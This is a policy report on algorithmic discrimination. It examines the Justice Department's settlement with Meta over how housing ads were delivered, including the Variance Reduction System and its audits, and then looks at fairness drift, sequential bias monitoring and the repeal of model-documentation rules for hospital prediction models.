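In June 2022, before the federal government retreated from disparate-impact cases, the Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over how it delivered housing ads. They settled the same day. Meta agreed to keep the audiences of most housing ads close to a numerical target for race and sex, and the settlement put its algorithm under regular outside checks. This was the department's first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*.

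### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, such as adults who live near a certain town. Facebook then decides which of those people do see it. Whenever a user is about to reach a space for an ad, the company's software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

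total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Small differences in this prediction can have large effects. Suppose an advertiser bids $5 for a click, and the software predicts that 2 percent of men and 1.8 percent of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad scores 10 cents when the user is a man and 9 cents when the user is a woman. If the best rival ad scores 9.5 cents, the ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, even though the advertiser did not specify a sex.

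Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that ad delivery skews in practice. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads, comparing ads with the same target audience but different budgets or content. An ad's audience was over 55 percent men on a very low budget and under 45 percent on a high one, probably because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women. Content mattered more, with bodybuilding ads reaching audiences that were over 80 percent men and cosmetics ads reaching audiences that were over 90 percent women.

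Users' reactions to the ads couldn't fully explain this. The researchers made some pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. The ads went to different audiences depending on the hidden picture, which suggests Facebook's software was classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

Facebook tells advertisers the region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. To infer race, auditors use voter records that list it. They upload lists that contain only Black people from some regions and only white people from others, so a viewer's region reveals their race.

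With identical targeting, Ali and colleagues' ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male. The audience was 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads and 75 percent Black for taxi company ads. For housing ads, it ranged from just over 51 percent Black to over 72 percent Black. These are the extremes from a small set of ads, so they don't show how skewed job and housing ads are in general.

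### From the experiments to a settlement

The US housing department, HUD, charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. Facebook said HUD had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system had contributed to discrimination. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) describes a later test in which the government placed more than 150 ads for real homes in two neighbouring towns in the New York area, one more than 60 percent African American and the other more than 90 percent white. The target audience lived near the towns and contained equal numbers of Black and white people of similar income, age and sex. Over more than 80,000 deliveries, Facebook disproportionately showed white users homes in the mostly white town and Black users homes in the mostly Black town.

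The department also alleged a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. Until 2019, housing advertisers could exclude users by sex or by "multicultural affinity", Facebook's label for groups such as African Americans. The software learns from clicks, and people who never saw a housing ad couldn't click on one, so it would probably have underestimated their interest even after Facebook removed the exclusion options.

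Removing protected traits from the software's inputs didn't solve the problem either. Facebook had a tool that took an advertiser's list of customers and found similar users. In one test with a list of men, the original version delivered the ad to an audience that was 99 percent male. After Facebook stopped the tool from using sex, age and several other traits, the audience was still more than 95 percent male. According to the department, Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing such inputs would not be enough.

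In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using that tool for housing ads and to pay a penalty of $115,054. This was the legal maximum, and Meta earned that amount from advertising about every half-minute in 2021. The threat of a trial was a stronger incentive, because the settlement would lapse if the two sides failed to agree on targets for the new system. They announced an agreement in January 2023.

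### How the Variance Reduction System works

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system counts impressions (one impression is one showing of an ad to one user) and calculates two ratios for each group:

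eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible users ÷ impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who use Facebook more. If two eligible women saw 100 ads each last month and one eligible man saw 300, the eligible ratio for women is 200/500, or 40 percent, although women make up two-thirds of the audience.

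The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The system calculates one variance for sex and another for race. An invented ad shows how the calculation for race works:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
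| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The gaps add up to 24 points, and the variance is half that, or 12 percent. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 120 would have to move from white users to people in the other three groups for the two sets of ratios to match.

Users state their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race, which it does by combining census data on surnames and postcodes. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain postcode. For someone with that surname in that postcode, the estimated odds of being Black rather than white are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, which is a 67 percent chance. Meta counts a person as belonging to a group if the estimate is above 50 percent.

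The VRS changes an ad's bids while the ad is running. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains that before each auction, a program receives the latest measurement of which groups have seen too little or too much of the ad, along with a numerical summary of the user. The program uses both to determine whether to raise the bid. In the earlier example, multiplying the $5 bid by 1.1 when the user is a woman would raise the ad's score from 9 cents to 9.9 cents, enough to beat its rival.

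Meta's engineers trained the program on past auctions, rewarding it with a point for each impression that went to an under-served group and subtracting one for each that went to an over-served group. If women have seen too little of an ad and 30 of its next 50 impressions go to women, the program scores 30 − 20, or 10.

The program never receives an individual's race or sex, so it can steer ads towards a group only if the numerical summary contains some information about who belongs to it. The remedy therefore depends on proxies for race and sex, as the original skew did.

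### The targets and the checks every four months

The agreement allowed some ads to miss the mark. It set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is at most 10 percent or at most 5 percent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* explains that the targets applied in stages. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

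| Measure | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also had slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions, and none for smaller ads.

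A 10 percent variance limit is generous. If men and women each make up half of an ad's eligible audience, Meta can deliver 60 percent of the impressions to men and 40 percent to women and stay within the limit. Women would then see the ad at two-thirds the rate of men, which would fail the four-fifths rule used in hiring. With a variance of 5 percent, the ratio would be 45/55, or 0.82, which would just pass.

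Meta had to report its coverage every four months and have an outside reviewer verify it. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and neither side could propose a firm that had already worked for it on the case. Few audits of algorithms define the consequences of failure as clearly as this one did. If Meta missed the targets once, it had to explain the cause and its plan to fix it. If it missed them twice in a row, either side could start a dispute process that might end in court.

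The reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse. For its 2023 and 2024 reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, Guidehouse recalculated each ad's variance from Meta's totals and got the same coverage as Meta, to a tenth of a percentage point. It also had Meta process a set of invented users and ads and compared Meta's results with its own. The 2024 report found that Meta's method of sampling the eligible audience was consistent with random sampling.

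These checks confirmed Meta's arithmetic but did much less to verify the counts behind it. Guidehouse received totals for each ad, not records of who had seen it. It ran no test ads and received no data on costs. If Meta had miscounted how many Black users saw an ad, Guidehouse would probably have reproduced the mistake. In one review, Guidehouse noted that the figures left out some housing ads that advertisers had placed in more than one special category.

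Meta's privacy measures made its compliance harder to check. The company adds random noise to its counts by race so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race. In Guidehouse's invented data, 54.2 percent of ads had a variance of 5 percent or less without the noise, but only 32.9 percent did with it. The noise generally made Meta's results look worse, which is reassuring about the company's compliance, but it also made the figure for any one ad unreliable. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent.

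### An independent test of the system

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of how the VRS affects real ads, with only the access any advertiser has. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once undeclared. Because Meta can reject undeclared housing ads, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each on three audiences, with separate campaigns for race and sex, which made 36 pairs. Every ad ran for a day on a $20 budget.

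In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of them, it fell below 5 percent. The system had less to correct in the 18 pairs that measured sex, because in 15 of them the variance was below 5 percent even without it. If housing ads behave similarly, Meta's targets for sex were easier to meet than they look.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS. Those ads therefore look close to the target partly because the estimate came from them. But the VRS clearly changed who saw the ads. Ads for golf and for a hair product used mainly by Black women would normally go to very different people, and with the VRS on they reached audiences with a similar racial mix.

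The VRS also made the ads less efficient. On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.82 percent fewer people and cost 12.02 percent more per person reached. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in variance. The two versions of each ad went to different sets of people, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Declaring an ad as housing could also affect its delivery in other ways.

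For the hair product, the researchers compared how many people in each group saw the ad with and without the system:

| Audience | Black users | White users | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −113 | +165 | −78 | −13 |
| 2 | −268 | −36 | −202 | −126 |
| 3 | −221 | +41 | −121 | −2 |

The race and sex columns come from separate campaigns. In four of the six comparisons, both groups lost, which is called levelling down. Missing an ad for a hair product does people little harm, but missing one for affordable flats could leave them worse off.

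Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without the system. They tested only one ad this way, but the difference suggests Meta tuned the system more strictly where a court could enforce a target.

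### How Meta could meet the target without showing more people the ads

The target counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw the ad. Counting each person once would fix this flaw.

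Coverage also counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. Meta had to keep the variance for race at or below 10 percent on 81 percent of the larger ads, so it could have left its biggest campaigns among the other 19 percent. The researchers estimated how much this could matter from a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19 percent of those ads accounted for 78.9 percent of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta left out large housing campaigns on purpose. Guidehouse could have checked, since it already had the number of impressions for each ad.

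The target also allows levelling down. Suppose an ad reaches 600 white users and 400 Black users when the eligible audience is evenly split. Showing it to 200 fewer white users would bring the variance to zero without benefiting any Black user. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad get at least as many impressions with the system as without it.

Small groups have even less protection, because the variance measures gaps in percentage points. If Black users make up 4 percent of an ad's eligible audience and none of them sees it, the variance can be as low as 4 percent. That ad would meet both the 10 percent and 5 percent limits.

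The target is also set relative to the audience the advertiser chooses. The settlement bans targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected traits, but advertisers can still upload lists of people, as Imana and colleagues did for ads they had declared as housing. If a landlord's list is 90 percent white, the VRS is designed to keep the group that sees the ad about 90 percent white.

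### Splitting the budget instead

Some extra cost seems unavoidable when a system has to win auctions it would otherwise have lost. But Imana and colleagues found a cheaper approach than Meta's. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with that of a single $20 campaign using the VRS.

In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, white users, women and men. The cost per person was also lower. The method is easier to explain to an advertiser than a program that adjusts hidden bids.

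Splitting an ad's budget by race isn't ready to replace the VRS. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them, using the same estimates from surnames and postcodes. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Dividing a small budget among more groups could also leave each share too small to be useful. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that fairness required the loss of reach under Meta's system.

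### What happened after June 2026

The settlement and the court's authority over the case were both due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved the settlement. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced that oversight ended, and there is no public sign of an extension. If nobody obtained one, the settlement expired under its own terms.

Meta also hasn't said publicly whether it still uses the VRS. Its page about the system, written by Austin, hasn't been updated since December 2023. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online documents, Meta's help pages still treated housing ads as a special category in September 2026, but this doesn't show how Meta delivers those ads.

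Public reports cover less than half of the time that Meta's system ran under supervision. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last of which covers ads up to August 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. The agreement required reviews until it ended but didn't require anyone to publish them.

The case reached the fourth of the five links, because a lawsuit made Meta change how it delivered ads and an independent test confirmed the change. Nobody seems to have measured whether more Black families then saw ads for homes in mostly white towns, or whether any moved there. The government could have checked who saw the ads by repeating its test in the two New York towns with the VRS running. People who missed housing ads before 2022 got nothing from the settlement, because the penalty went to the government.

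## Hospital prediction models: required documentation and monitoring after release

Under the court-supervised settlement, Meta had to report on its housing ads every four months. US hospitals, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether to keep checking the software they use to predict patients' risks, such as the chance of returning to the hospital within 30 days or of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model that is fair when a hospital installs it can become unfair later.

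### How a fair model becomes unfair

A prediction model learns how patients' characteristics related to their outcomes during one period. Those relationships change as the mix of patients shifts, treatments improve and staff record diagnoses differently. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, shows how large the effect can be. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1 percent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 percent, but only 2.8 percent died.

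Drift makes a model less fair if it affects some groups more than others. Suppose hospitals in richer areas are the first to adopt a better treatment. A model trained before the change will overestimate risk mainly for their patients. Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. If one clinic starts listing every chronic illness and another doesn't, the first clinic's patients will look sicker although their health hasn't changed.

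Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 English speakers and 100 Spanish speakers, and correctly predicts that 20 in each group will be readmitted without intervention. Nurses then phone the flagged patients, but only in English, and prevent 10 of the 20 readmissions among English speakers. The model now seems to overestimate English speakers' risk. If engineers retrain it on the new records, it will give English speakers lower scores, and nurses may stop calling patients who benefit from the calls.

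### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked three models that predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained the models on operations from 2013, without race as an input, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever software detected that predicted risks no longer matched actual outcomes for patients as a whole. The updates adjusted the predicted risks without rebuilding the model.

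Even at the start, the models did not work equally well for men and women. The share of readmissions that the model caught was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, and for pneumonia the difference was 18 points. Yet all three models were more accurate for women overall, by 9 to 13 points, because they wrongly flagged fewer women. This accuracy gap then widened in all three models, and updating had mixed effects on it:

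| Model | Number of updates | Accuracy gap between women and men, without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Death | 2 | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened | Widened about as much |

The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had emerged. In the readmission model, the gaps between Black and white patients stayed stable.

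Some gaps narrowed because predictions got worse for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. The pneumonia model's predicted risks became less realistic for men but stayed about as realistic for women, so the gap between the sexes shrank. Updating the model made its predictions more realistic for both sexes but helped men more, so in later years the gap was wider than it was without updates. A hospital that judged the update by this gap alone would have rejected an improvement for both sexes.

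The updates responded to average performance, and men accounted for 91 percent of the operations. If a model's error rate were 10 percent for everyone and then doubled for women, the overall rate would rise only to 10.9 percent, which a hospital could easily overlook.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Even with 1.7 million operations, they had too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and white. They built the models from old records, so they couldn't measure how a model's own effect on care changes its fairness. But the study is good evidence that one test before release isn't enough, and that updating a model for the average patient won't reliably keep it fair.

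### Setting up a continuous audit

A hospital that wants to catch these changes has to make several choices before it starts:

1. The measure, such as the share of readmissions that the model misses.
2. The groups to compare, including combinations such as Black women if there are enough patients.
3. The window, meaning how many weeks or months of results go into each comparison.
4. The threshold at which someone must act, and who that person is.

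In the pneumonia model, one gap between women and men widened while another narrowed, so the conclusion depends on which measure a hospital monitors. Checking results over a short period reveals sudden changes but includes few patients, and a longer period can hide a new problem by averaging it with earlier results. Results also arrive late, because a hospital has to wait 30 days after discharge to know whether a patient was readmitted in that time.

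### Why monthly tests produce false alarms

Once it has made these choices, the hospital could run an ordinary significance test every month. At the usual 5 percent level, a fair model has a 5 percent chance of failing any one test. If each test uses only that month's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in n months is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The risk of at least one false alarm from monthly testing is 46 percent after one year and 95 percent after five. If each test also includes all earlier patients, the risk grows more slowly but still reaches about 19 percent after ten tests. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one.

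Making each test stricter can leave smaller gaps undetected. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tried a correction that starts with a permitted false alarm rate of 2.5 percent and halves it with each test. By the twelfth test the rate is about 0.001 percent, so only a very large gap would trigger an alarm.

### A test that allows constant checking

Chugg and colleagues recommend a sequential test, which an auditor can check as often as she likes. It works like a series of bets. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model misses more readmissions in group B than in group A. She starts with an imaginary $1 and looks at pairs of readmitted patients, one from each group. Before she sees each pair, she decides what share of her money to bet, λ. Her money then changes as follows:

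new total = old total × [1 + λ × (B − A)]

B is 1 if the model missed the group B patient's readmission and 0 if it predicted it. A is defined the same way for the group A patient. If λ is 0.2, her total grows by 20 percent when the model misses only the group B patient and shrinks by 20 percent when it misses only the group A patient. If the model misses both patients or neither, her total stays the same.

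If the model misses both groups equally often, the bets are fair and her total stays at $1 on average. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, and many auditors placed the same bets and stopped at $20, the winners' totals alone would bring the group's average above $1. She can therefore check her total every day for years and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

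In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test almost always detected unfairness sooner than alternatives with the same false alarm rate. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster, but its false alarm rate was above 50 percent. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, though it can miss a gap that soon closes.

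### How long a small group takes

Each pair needs a patient from both groups, so the smaller group sets the pace. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year and 8.6 percent of patients are readmitted, as in the veterans' data. A group with 5 percent of the operations would have 43 readmissions a year, and a group with 20 percent would have 172. If the model misses 30 percent of readmissions in the largest group, the betting test would take roughly this long on average:

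| Share missed in the smaller group | Pairs needed | Time for a group with 5% of operations | Time for a group with 20% of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 40% | 280 | 6.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 35% | 1,070 | 25 years | 6 years |

Halving the gap makes the test take about four times as long. These figures assume that the auditor bets the ideal share from the start. In practice she has to learn it from the results, which takes longer. Tolerating small gaps also slows detection. If the hospital wants an alarm only for gaps above 5 points, a true gap of 10 points takes roughly four times as long to detect as with no tolerance.

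The small number of patients is the main cause of the delay, whichever test the hospital uses. A single ordinary test would need about 350 readmitted patients from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap. The auditor could roughly halve the times in the table by comparing each patient from the small group with the average of many patients from the large one.

Hospitals could save more time by pooling their results. Twenty hospitals like this one could detect the 10-point gap in about four months instead of six and a half years. However, pooling can hide a problem at a single hospital, as it did for individual positions at pymetrics' clients. Electronic record vendors are well placed to do the pooling. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74 percent of hospitals with predictive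 AI in 2025 used models from their record vendor.

### The federal rule on source attributes

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required these vendors to document their predictive models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. If certified software offers a predictive tool, the vendor must give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, which together amount to a model card.

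Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main topics of the required documentation, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the vendor will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors must disclose whether the tool uses certain demographic data, and must present the information in plain language, on screen or behind a link. The information is meant to help users decide for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and safe, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The required information includes both a tool's output and its intended use, so a buyer of the cost-based risk score could have noticed that the two didn't match.

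The documentation requirement applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington explains in *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). It therefore doesn't cover models that hospitals build for themselves. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* notes that health care providers ultimately have to evaluate the information themselves.

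ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, according to Nonalgorithmic. No published study appears to have counted how many hospitals received complete information, or how many rejected or changed a model because of it.

### The decision to remove it

The duty ends on 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, including some unrelated to AI. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). But it still drops the source attributes and the requirement that vendors manage the risks of their predictive tools.

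Besides pointing out that clinicians rarely read the cards, ONC argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost. When ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. There was little evidence either way, since the requirement had applied to vendors for less than a year.

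A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some said the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them.

The opponents have the better argument about the documentation's readers, because a doctor on a night shift can't replace the hospital's sepsis model. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. That will be easier for a large hospital system than for a rural hospital with 20 beds and no data scientists.

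Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule their software. In the Texas part of a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, but 84 percent were approved after clinicians reviewed them. If Medicare broke down such records by race, it could see whether the software wrongly held up some groups' treatment more often.

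### Which hospitals test for bias

Hospitals with the least capacity to test a model often rely most on the vendor's claims. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those, 74 percent had tested at least some of their models for bias on their own patients, and 57 percent had tested most or all of them, up from 44 percent in 2023. Another 21 percent didn't know whether they had tested any. After release, 58 percent monitored most or all of their models.

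The share that tested most or all models for bias varied widely:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 38% | 55% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Rural | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 47% | 61% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in a system grew from 16 to 31 points in a year. A study of the 2023 survey found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they developed their own or had higher profit margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

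These figures probably overstate how well patients are protected. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited took part in 2024. A hospital's test may also include too few patients to detect a gap. If a hospital performs 1,000 operations a year, a group that accounts for 5 percent of them would have about four readmissions a year, and the betting test would take about 65 years to detect a 10-point gap. Small hospitals therefore need vendors to pool results across hospitals. The outgoing rule's risk management requirement at least gave vendors a reason to consider doing so.

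Hospitals are also adopting tools that are harder to test this way. By 2025, 77 percent used generative AI, most often to write notes from recordings of appointments. Hospitals can check a readmission model's prediction within 30 days, but somebody has to compare a note with the recording to find out what the software left out.

The survey recorded whether hospitals had tested for bias, but not what they found or changed. No published study appears to have measured whether any group of patients received better care because a hospital read a model's source attributes or monitored its fairness.
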